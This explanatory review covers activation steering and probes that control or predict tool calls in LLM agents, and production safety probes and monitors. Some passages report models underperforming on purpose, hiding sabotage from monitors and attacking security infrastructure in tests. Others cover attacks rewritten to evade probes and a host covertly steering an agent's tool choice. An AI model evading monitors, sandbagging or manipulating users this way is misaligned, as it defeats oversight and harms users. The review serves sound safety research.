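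In Llama-3.1-70B, activations at tool steps are nearly at right angles to the steering vector, yet adding the vector suppresses calls. A probe still finds a readable signal, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the direction that best controls a call need not be the one that best reveals it. A small cosine is also weak evidence that the vector plays no part in ordinary calls. An activation has a small cosine with any one direction when most of the activation lies in other directions, even if groups of activations differ clearly along that direction.

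To explain an ordinary tool call, a researcher needs to show that the feature's value differs between requests that lead to a call and requests that don't, and that changing the feature by that amount accounts for the difference in behaviour. Gong and colleagues came closest to showing this when they reset only the position along the call direction and recovered the original decisions, though their result applies to their filtered coding prompts. A stricter test would use the feature to predict the model's mistakes on new requests, then check whether correcting the feature also corrects the mistakes.

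### Which study ran which test

The table covers the five main studies that steer or remove features linked to tool calls. A dash means the test is not among the study's main results. The output-direction control compares a vector with one that only raises the score of the target word.

| Study | Random control | Output-direction control | Natural activation range | Held-out prompts | Ablation in the model | Full-task outcome |
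|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Yes | — | Partly: adds the average natural gap | Yes, but filtered | Yes, five features | — |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly: patches natural differences | Yes, for the synthetic tools | — | Only for reading, not steering |
| Chen and colleagues, call rates | — | — | Yes, by holding positions fixed | Yes | Yes | Answer accuracy with live search |
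| Chen and colleagues, headings | One model | — | — | Yes | Yes | Accuracy and recovered details |
| Shi and colleagues | Only for prediction | — | — | Partly, plus a second benchmark | Halved, not removed | Only tool and arguments |

None of the five studies shows that steering tool calls improves the final result more than adding a random vector of equal length would. Gong and Wu and their colleagues, whose studies have the best controls, compare steering with random directions but don't test whether it helps a model finish a task. Chen and colleagues measure accuracy in both of their papers, but they report a random control for only one model, on maths problems. Repeating the live-search experiment with a random vector of equal length would test this, at least for questions about obscure subjects.

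## Do the effects last through an agent's multi-step work?

Most of the interventions described so far changed one decision in response to one request. An agent on a longer task makes a series of decisions, and each depends on the text that earlier ones added to its context. Steering one step therefore changes the context of every later step, even without further steering.

Suppose the agent has looked up the weather in Bergen and now has to tell Tom. Its last prompt token follows a forecast instead of a request, so a direction that researchers extracted from requests may no longer apply. The agent may also have already decided to email Tom when it wrote "check the forecast, then email Tom". Steering it away from the tool call then has to overcome that plan, which is still in the context. If the agent invents an address, that address becomes input to the next step.

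Adding a direction once in the middle of a long conversation tests whether it still works at that point. To learn whether the effects last, researchers have to intervene throughout a task and score the outcome.

### One decision in a long conversation

Gong and colleagues tested a single decision. They stopped conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, just before an agent reply and added or subtracted the call direction there. For Qwen3-8B, the direction came from coding prompts with one tool and one request. The benchmark's telecom conversations had up to 15,690 tokens and 43 tools.

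Subtracting the direction stopped 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's tool calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of its text replies into calls. A random direction of equal length had these effects on 1.5% and 0% of turns, respectively. Both interventions still work in long conversations, but much less reliably than on the coding prompts, where they worked every time.

The table shows all seven models, each with its own direction. The researchers used telecom conversations for the Qwen models and retail conversations for the other two. Random directions never produced a call on any model, so the table gives the random control only for stopping calls.

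| Model | Calls stopped | Calls stopped, random direction | Text replies turned into calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 17.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 0.5% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 2.0% | 45.0% |

Results on short prompts did not reliably predict these multi-step results. Qwen3-8B had the best scores on the coding prompts but the lowest rate of stopped calls here. Granite, whose direction often failed on single requests in new domains, lost nearly all its calls. Qwen3.5-4B's result is the oddest. Adding its direction produced a call on only 7.5% of text turns, even though Gong and colleagues had estimated that direction from telecom conversations. Their summary score for this model, 47.9%, averages the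 two interventions and hides the difference between them.

Adding the direction failed on 30% of Qwen3-8B's text turns, even though it raised the marker's logit by 19.42 on average, compared with 7.39 on the coding prompts. Either the marker started much further behind the best text token on some turns, or adding the direction also raised the text tokens' logits. Gong and colleagues again looked only at the first token and did not let the conversation continue, so the results can't show whether the agent would have made the stopped call one turn later.

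### How errors add up

If an intervention works with probability $p$ at each step, and the steps are independent, it works at all $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{all } n) = p^n$$

If each step succeeds independently, an intervention that works 90% of the time per step would work at all ten steps in only 35% of runs. At 97.0%, the rate for Qwen3-14B and the highest in the table, it would do so in 74% of runs. Reaching 90% of runs would take a rate of about 99% per step.

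Steps in one conversation are probably not independent. If all the failures fell in the same tenth of the runs, the other 90% would have none. The calculation also treats every failure as equally serious. If steering towards a search fails once, the agent may still search at the next step, but if steering against an email fails once, the email has already gone to Tom. An agent that keeps trying needs to get past the intervention only once, and at Qwen3-8B's rate of 36.7%, three independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time.

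Unwanted effects accumulate in the same way. Steering with a random direction stopped 2.0% of Granite's calls. At that rate, if the steps are independent, about 18% of ten-call runs would lose at least one call because of the disturbance alone.

### Letting the readout choose the tool

Wu and colleagues ran whole tasks but did not steer the model. On twenty airline tasks from τ-bench, they compared the activation at each tool call with the tool vectors. When the closest vector belonged to a tool the model had not chosen, the software replaced the model's choice, unless a check showed that the arguments would not fit.

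Across five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, task success with the override ranged from 30 percentage points lower to 5 points higher than in new runs without it. With twenty tasks, that is between six fewer successes and one more. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the override helps or hurts. On Gemma 3 4B, the best of four layers gave a gain of 10 points, but choosing the layer after seeing the results biases the estimate towards a gain.

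Always replacing the model's tool choice with the readout's would probably lower accuracy, because on BFCL the readout was less accurate than the models themselves. Overriding only doubtful cases might not help either. The warning signal is a small gap between the two closest tool vectors, and the smaller that gap, the less clearly the readout indicates which tool to use instead.

Wu and colleagues suggest two other explanations: replacing a call could disrupt the model's plan, and a longer context could weaken the readout. In a side experiment relevant to context length, they measured how many directions it takes to capture 90% of the variation among tool vectors. On Gemma 3 4B, the number rose to 57 for a list of 500 tools, then fell to 27 for 750 tools, when the prompt reached about 16,000 tokens. Without tool descriptions, the prompt stayed under 12,000 tokens and the number was 122 for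 2,000 tools. Long prompts therefore seem to blur the differences between tools on this model, and the longest telecom conversations are about as long as the prompts where the number fell. However, Qwen 3 4B showed no such fall, and the experiment lengthened the tool list, not the conversation.

### Steering at every step

In their paper on steering at headings, Chen and colleagues added the vector at every heading as the agent reasoned, called a tool and read the result in a loop until it gave a final answer. The steering removed most tool calls on maths problems but far fewer on questions about current facts. On vague requests, where the agent had to ask the user for details, the reduction ranged from 9% to 65%.

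One explanation is that the need for a tool persists. A model that skips a calculator call can work out the sum itself, but a model that skips a search still lacks the fact at the next heading and gets another chance to look for it. The vectors for searching and asking may also be weaker than the one for code. Call rates for each step would help separate these explanations, but the researchers report only average calls per task. The live-search experiment in their call-rate paper adds little evidence about long runs because the models made only about one search per question.

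Repeated steering can also damage the text. When software steers every token, the altered activations stay in the model's memory of the conversation, and later tokens attend to them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures this over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, for five concepts unrelated to tools. Steering with a difference of averages gave replies that were both fluent and on the concept 36% of the time at the first turn but 10% at the last, because the model had fallen into repetition. The rate fell from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method and from 91% to 71% with an instruction in the system prompt. The researchers had tuned each method's strength on the first turn.

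Constant steering can make a model's replies more repetitive over a conversation, and the size of the effect depends on which behavior is steered. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), constantly steering Llama 3.3 70B against dismissive replies raised the share of repeated four-token phrases within a reply from about 4% to 18% by turn 9. The share stayed below 5% when the model was steered against dishonest replies. The paper doesn't steer tool calls, but adding a tool-call direction at every token could cause the same problem, and a test on single requests would miss it.

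### Two gains on whole tasks

Steering every token can also improve an agent's results on long tasks. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) stored activations from an agent's past attempts at simulated tasks such as household chores and online shopping. They contrasted successful attempts with failed ones or, where successes were rare, useful steps with repeated or invalid commands within a failed attempt. For each new task, the software retrieves similar past tasks, builds a vector from their contrasts and adds it at every token the agent writes.

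The table shows the average over four benchmarks. This average is only a rough summary because it mixes success rates with average rewards. CAA and Mass-Mean are existing methods that use one fixed vector for every task.

| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| Fixed vector, CAA | 18.6 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| Fixed vector, Mass-Mean | 24.7 | 26.0 | 31.9 |
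| Vector built for each task | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Written workflow in the prompt | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| Written workflow and vector | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

The vectors built for each task beat no memory on all three models, but written instructions did better still. The fixed vectors are closer to a call direction, which is also a single average used for all requests. One fixed-vector method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), did worse than no steering on every model, and on the shopping tasks it cut Qwen3-8B's score from 46.3 to 20.7.

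The task-specific vectors produced substantial gains in some cases, such as raising Qwen3-8B's success rate on the household tasks from 39.6% to 56.7%. But the vectors push the agent towards better behaviour in general, not towards or away from tool calls, and part of the gain could come from fewer repeated commands. The main comparison also doesn't include a random vector of equal length as a control.

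Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, steered teams of agents that write software together. Agents in such teams sometimes do another agent's job, for example when a reviewer rewrites the code instead of commenting on it. For each role, the researchers averaged the difference between activations with and without the role's instructions to get a vector $v$. They also trained a probe that estimates the probability $p$ that the agent is overstepping its role. At every token, the software computes

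$$h' = h + \alpha\, p\, v$$

The steering push is close to zero while the agent keeps to its role and grows when the probe detects a problem. This addresses one weakness of constant steering, which disturbs the agent even when nothing is wrong.

On 1,200 software tasks, steering reduced the share with at least one overstep from 42.7% to 7.8% in a team running on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 25.3% to 7.8% in another running on Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on good examples reduced it to 11.5% and 19.3%, respectively. Steering also raised the score for the finished software by 10% to 11%, and the teams finished 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. Yang and colleagues built the vectors and probes from a separate dataset, which makes the result more convincing, but their main comparison includes no random vector. They also steered a broader outcome than a tool call, so the result shows that steering can help over a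 long task, but not that a call direction would.

### Reasoning before the call

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and several of the tool-use studies prevented this. Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, in which the prompt already contains an empty reasoning block. In their call-rate paper, Chen and colleagues could read the decision of a reasoning model only after bypassing its reasoning. In their synthetic tests, Wu and colleagues started the model's answer with the opening of a JSON call, so it could not reason first.

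Reasoning can change the decision. One of Shi and colleagues' models asked for missing information much more often after reasoning. Reasoning also changes what an intervention at the last prompt token can do. Wu and colleagues steer at the last layer, which affects only the scores for the first output token. If the model reasons before acting, this could directly change only the first token of the reasoning. Steering at a middle layer leaves an altered activation that later tokens can attend to, so some of the effect might last until the tool call, but experiments that stop at the first token can't measure how much.

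Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a linear probe could predict a reasoning model's tool-call decision from its activations before it generated its answer, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering along the decision direction made the reasoning longer and flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. When the decision flipped, the written reasoning often justified the new choice instead of resisting it. In those cases, someone reading the agent's log would find plausible reasons for a call that the steering had caused.

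If the decision is readable that early, software can act on it without steering. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* proposes a method in which a probe reads the prompt's activations at all layers, and software then writes the start of the reply. If the probe predicts that no tool is necessary, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it begins by saying that a tool is needed. Unlike a steering vector, this sentence stays in the context, so it is available to the agent in later steps and visible to anyone who reads the log. But the method depends on the early signal being right.

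Activations do not always predict a decision well early in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) tests probes at four points in the written reasoning of policies that can either act or abstain. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, the probes predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as a text-only classifier (0.63). At the end of the reasoning, the AUROC was 0.976, but this figure is hard to interpret because the activations may by then simply contain what the model has just written.

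The two findings may be compatible. In some tests, the request largely determines whether a tool is needed, so a probe can predict the call before any reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, the text gives little information about the decision, so more depends on the reasoning. In cases like these, a probe or steering vector applied at the last prompt token would come before the model has made a decision to read or change.

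## What would it take to use features on a deployed agent?

To use features on an agent that serves customers, an operator needs access to the model's activations, features that fit the current model and tools, and evidence that the features work better than simpler controls. Google and OpenAI already read activations in models that the public uses to detect dangerous requests or answers, and Anthropic has tested a similar system on production traffic. In their accounts of these systems, none of the three companies describes using activations to predict, explain or steer tool selection.

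### Access to the activations

A customer of a closed model sends text through an API and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Only the provider can read or change the activations. A bank that wanted a tool-need probe for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, would have to ask OpenAI to build one.

An operator who runs an open-weight model can access its activations, but standard serving software returns only tokens. *Kiji Inspector*, an open-source toolkit for explaining tool selection, includes patches that make vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, return activations too. Collecting activations seems feasible even for very large models. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, modified an inference server and collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters.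 Goodfire's engineers can also use the server to steer the model partway through its written reasoning.

### Refitting, thresholds and side effects

Features are specific to one version of a model. An update changes the activations, so the operator has to extract directions and train probes again, or at least check that the old ones still work. Tatsat and Shater warn that sparse features may also change with the model checkpoint and with how researchers train the autoencoder. If either changes, an auditor's list of labelled features could become useless.

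The amount of work depends on the kind of feature. A tool vector takes two or three example requests, so adding a tool to the list is easy. A call direction takes a few hundred prompts, and the heading experiments suggest that the operator should extract it again after changing the call format. A sparse autoencoder takes far more data and computation, and someone then has to label its units again.

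A probe also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises a warning. As the tests on BFCL suggested, a threshold from one set of tools may not suit another, and Tatsat and Shater conclude that operators must recalibrate. The right threshold also depends on the cost of each kind of error. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on several validation datasets:

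$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ were set to 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. These weights suit a service where attacks are very rare and most users want ordinary help. Someone running a payment agent might reasonably accept many more false alarms to catch one bad payment.

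A monitor that only reads activations doesn't change the reply, so it can do harm only through false alarms and the trust people place in it. Steering can damage answers that have nothing to do with tools, and in the heading experiments accuracy fell even for a model that searched as often as before. Steering may also fail to fix what a probe detects. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) covers probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Steering did not correct them in any of the seven models, and in models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's own output confidence detected them about as well as the probe or better. An operator who steers would need to compare results on ordinary tasks with steering on and off, including tasks that involve no tools, and repeat the comparison after every update.

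Reading features adds little computation. For a model with $d = 4{,}096$ numbers per token, a linear probe takes 4,096 multiplications, and a sparse autoencoder with $8d$ units takes $8d^2$, or about 134 million, to encode one activation. An 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion multiplications to process one token, so encoding one activation adds less than 2%, and a tool monitor has to do this only at decision points. Paying people to label data, check warnings and maintain the modified server will likely cost more than the computation.

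### Probes on live traffic

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed account of activation probes for a deployed model. They built probes that detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and say their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes read the user's input. They leave training probes on the model's output, which would include its tool calls, to future work.

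Long prompts make it hard to monitor an agent with a probe, and tool results keep lengthening an agent's context. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 2 in a 200-token prompt but about −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the attack in the longer one. Using the highest token score instead avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a 1,000-token prompt triggers a false alarm about 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

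Kramár and colleagues found both failures. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table shows the share of cases each classifier got wrong.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% |
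| Probe with 20 maximum scores | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe, best window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% |

These probes were trained only on short prompts and single- or multi-turn conversations. Adding long prompts to another probe's training data also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe still missed 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to hide their purpose, so a low error rate on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that a probe will catch attacks designed to evade it.

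A probe can also decide when to call in a more expensive check. With a probe score $s$ and two thresholds, the rule is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending about 8% of cases to Flash. This gave a lower weighted error than either one alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide. The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. The same approach could apply to tool calls, with a person as the second check when the call is hard to reverse.

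Anthropic uses a similar design against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. A lightweight probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which adds about 1% to compute. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that combines linear probes with external classifiers. The full system uses one fortieth of the computation of the paper's baseline and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. According to a summary by United Nations University, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges and has a weight of 55% in the final score.

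With GPT-5.6, the predecessor of Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations. OpenAI says in the system card that these classifiers focus on sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the output pauses while a separate check determines whether to block or resume it.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a tool-call monitor seems to rely on text. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check Astra's written reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stop suspicious activity automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before the task continues, and in the API the task stops. OpenAI does not mention activations, and the monitor checks whether an action is authorised, not whether the model chose a suitable tool.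 OpenAI warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Kiji Inspector

Hapke and Cardozo (2026), in *Explaining AI agent decisions with the kiji inspector*, promise that Kiji Inspector, from the software company Dataiku, will report the features that "drove the agent to pick a specific tool".

Their method starts with pairs of synthetic requests on the same subject that need different tools. For example, "What is the latest version of Product X?" needs a tool that reads a file, while "Set the latest version of Product X to v3.2.1" needs one that writes to it. They run the model on these requests and record the activation at the token where it commits to a tool. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations without using the pairings, then use the pairs to find units whose activations differ between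 tool choices. A language model labels those units, and they test whether each label identifies the tokens that activate its unit.

The scenarios cover 32 tools across five domains, including customer support and investment analysis. Pretrained autoencoders are available for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models and, experimentally, for Gemma 3 27B. An operator whose agent uses other tools can write new scenarios and train a new autoencoder. The developers used four NVIDIA B200 data-centre processors for training.

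None of the steps that Hapke and Cardozo describe changes the model while it runs. They say that comparing pairs identifies features that "correlate with different decisions". In the example above, the second request is also a command and contains a version number, so a unit that responds to version numbers would separate the pair whether or not it influenced the choice. The token test checks what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the output. It therefore can't establish what QCon AI's *Opening the Black Box*, the announcement of a talk by Hapke, promises, which is that this evaluation "verifies that our explanations pinpoint correct causal mechanisms".

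The README of Kiji Inspector mentions causal ablation experiments but gives no results. Hapke and Cardozo say that early testing revealed agents that chose the right tool for the wrong reason. To show this, they would need to remove the supposed reason and see the choice change. Until they publish such a test, a report from the toolkit is best treated as a list of hypotheses to check.

### Controls that need no activations

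The operator of an agent can change the prompt, restrict the available tool calls, check each call before it runs, or read the model's reasoning. These controls also work on models the operator doesn't host, if the provider supports them. To be worth using, steering or probing has to offer something these controls don't.

Prompting is the obvious competitor to steering. On general concepts, *AxBench* found it far better, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer an explanation. An instruction in the prompt also changes the activations of the reply, and a researcher can measure the change by running the same reply with and without the instruction. The change is large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally at every token. They therefore let the activation itself determine the strength:

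$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w^\top h + b)\,v$$

Heyman and Vandeputte train $w$, $b$ and $v$ to imitate successful prompts. Their method beat existing forms of steering on three benchmarks, and they say it compares favourably with prompting on *AxBench* and in steering a model's persona. They didn't test tool calls.

The most direct comparison of prompting and steering for tool calls is Shi and colleagues' test on ACEBench. Adding one sentence to the prompt came within two points of steering on overall accuracy but made the model miss far more of the needed calls. An operator could probably improve on that sentence, since they can rewrite a prompt or tool description many times in the time it takes to fit and test a steering vector. But prompts are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a web page or email that the agent reads contains instructions that compete with the operator's. Such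 text can't directly contradict a steering vector, which the software adds to the model's activations, but it still affects those activations.

Software can forbid a tool call more reliably than steering can. Many APIs let a developer turn tools off for one reply, require a call, or name the tool the model must use. On a local server, the software can set the tool-call marker's logit to $-\infty$, which makes its probability exactly zero, and refuse to execute any call the model writes in another format. Subtracting the call direction left most of Qwen3-8B's calls in place in long conversations. These software controls don't determine when a call is appropriate, but a probe could estimate whether one is needed, and the software could then allow or forbid it. This would avoid the side effects of steering, though the probe would still make errors.

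A permission check runs after the model has written the call and before the software executes it. It can inspect the arguments, which no steering study has managed to control, and apply rules such as a maximum amount or a list of approved recipients. The check has to be outside the agent's reach. OpenAI tested what its models do after an automatic reviewer rejects a command, and Astra never tried to exploit a poor configuration to get around the reviewer. In a different test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra in none. The safety of a check that relies on the agent's cooperation would therefore depend on which model the agent uses.

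Written reasoning can reveal what an agent intends before it acts, and OpenAI found earlier that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. But its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI says most of this evidence comes from tests where it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, "with significant compute cost".

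This makes methods that don't depend on the written reasoning more valuable, and OpenAI itself calls for them. But a tool-use probe may not catch what the text hides. The studies of tool calls used models that weren't told to hide anything, and some attacks got past Gemini's probe.

### Redirecting calls without a trace

Whoever controls the server can use the same techniques against the agent's user. Suppose a company hosts an open model for a shopping agent with one tool for searching all shops and another for searching a partner's shop. The host could add the difference between the two tool vectors whenever a customer asks for a product. Wu and colleagues found that adding such a direction switches the tool the model picks. The log would contain the customer's request, an unchanged prompt and a well-formed call to a listed tool.

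Steering could be hard to detect because a steering vector could exist only in the server's memory, whereas a secret instruction in the system prompt would appear in a complete log and altered weights would no longer match the published file. Reading the agent's reasoning might not reveal the steering either, since Esakkiraja and colleagues found that models often justify a decision that steering has flipped.

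The host could rewrite the call directly, without interpretability, but the model's reasoning might then support a different tool from the one in the log, which could reveal the change. With steering, the reasoning and the call can agree. This risk follows from what the techniques can do, and Wu and colleagues do not report anyone using them this way.

Customers who have the same open weights can check whether the hosted model has been changed by running the logged prompts many times on a clean copy and comparing how often each tool appears. If the clean copy picks the partner's shop on 5% of requests and the hosted model picks it on 60%, something has changed, though it could be a different sampling setting or a compressed version of the weights. This test isn't possible with a closed model, so the customer would need an outside inspector with access to the provider's server.

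### A warning about a payment

Tatsat and Shater, who work at Barclays, propose checks on agents with finance in mind. An operator would review a step when the probe indicates a need for a tool but the agent plans no call, and would flag a call as possibly unnecessary when the probe indicates no need. If the risk score is high, the software would isolate the action, block it or ask for approval.

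Suppose a bank runs an agent on GPT-OSS 20B with these probes, and the agent is about to call `send_payment`. A warning that the call is high-risk adds little, because the bank can already tell that from the tool's name, which is also where the probe's risk labels came from. A warning would be more useful for a general tool such as a command line, whose name doesn't reveal what a call will do, but the probe never learned to distinguish harmless commands from destructive ones.

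A warning that no tool is needed could be more informative, since it conflicts with what the agent is doing. Suppose the agent attempts 10,000 payments a month and 100 of them are ones that nobody asked for. On the held-out Nemotron steps, the probe signalled no need on 77% of the steps that needed no tool and on 26% of those that did. If those rates held for the bank's payments, the month would look like this:

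| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 payments nobody asked for | 77 | 23 |
| 9,900 legitimate payments | 2,574 | 7,326 |

Only 77 of the 2,651 warnings, or 2.9%, would be for bad payments. A payment with a warning is about three times as likely to be bad as the average payment, so the bank could reasonably hold it for a simple second check, such as a message to the customer. A warning would not justify refusing the payment or accusing anyone of fraud. The bank also could not treat a payment without a warning as safe, since 23 bad payments would get no warning. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but let more bad payments through.

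The warning also can't show whether the recipient and the amount are correct, because the probe reads the activations before the agent has written either. Rules outside the model can compare both with the invoice and catch a second payment of the same bill. A detector like that of Healy and colleagues, which reads the finished call, could add a signal, though its errors on the bank's own payments are unknown.

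If an auditor asks why the warning appeared, the bank could name the sparse features that contributed most to the probe's score, perhaps "numbers and numerical data". It could not say that these features made the agent pay, because Tatsat and Shater did not test the effect of removing them from the running model.

Before relying on the warnings, the bank would need to measure the error rates on its own payments. To estimate what share of bad payments the probe catches, to within about ten percentage points, the bank would need around 70 confirmed cases. Reviewers would also have to check payments without a warning, and at the rates above, they would have to check about 320 of those to find one bad payment.
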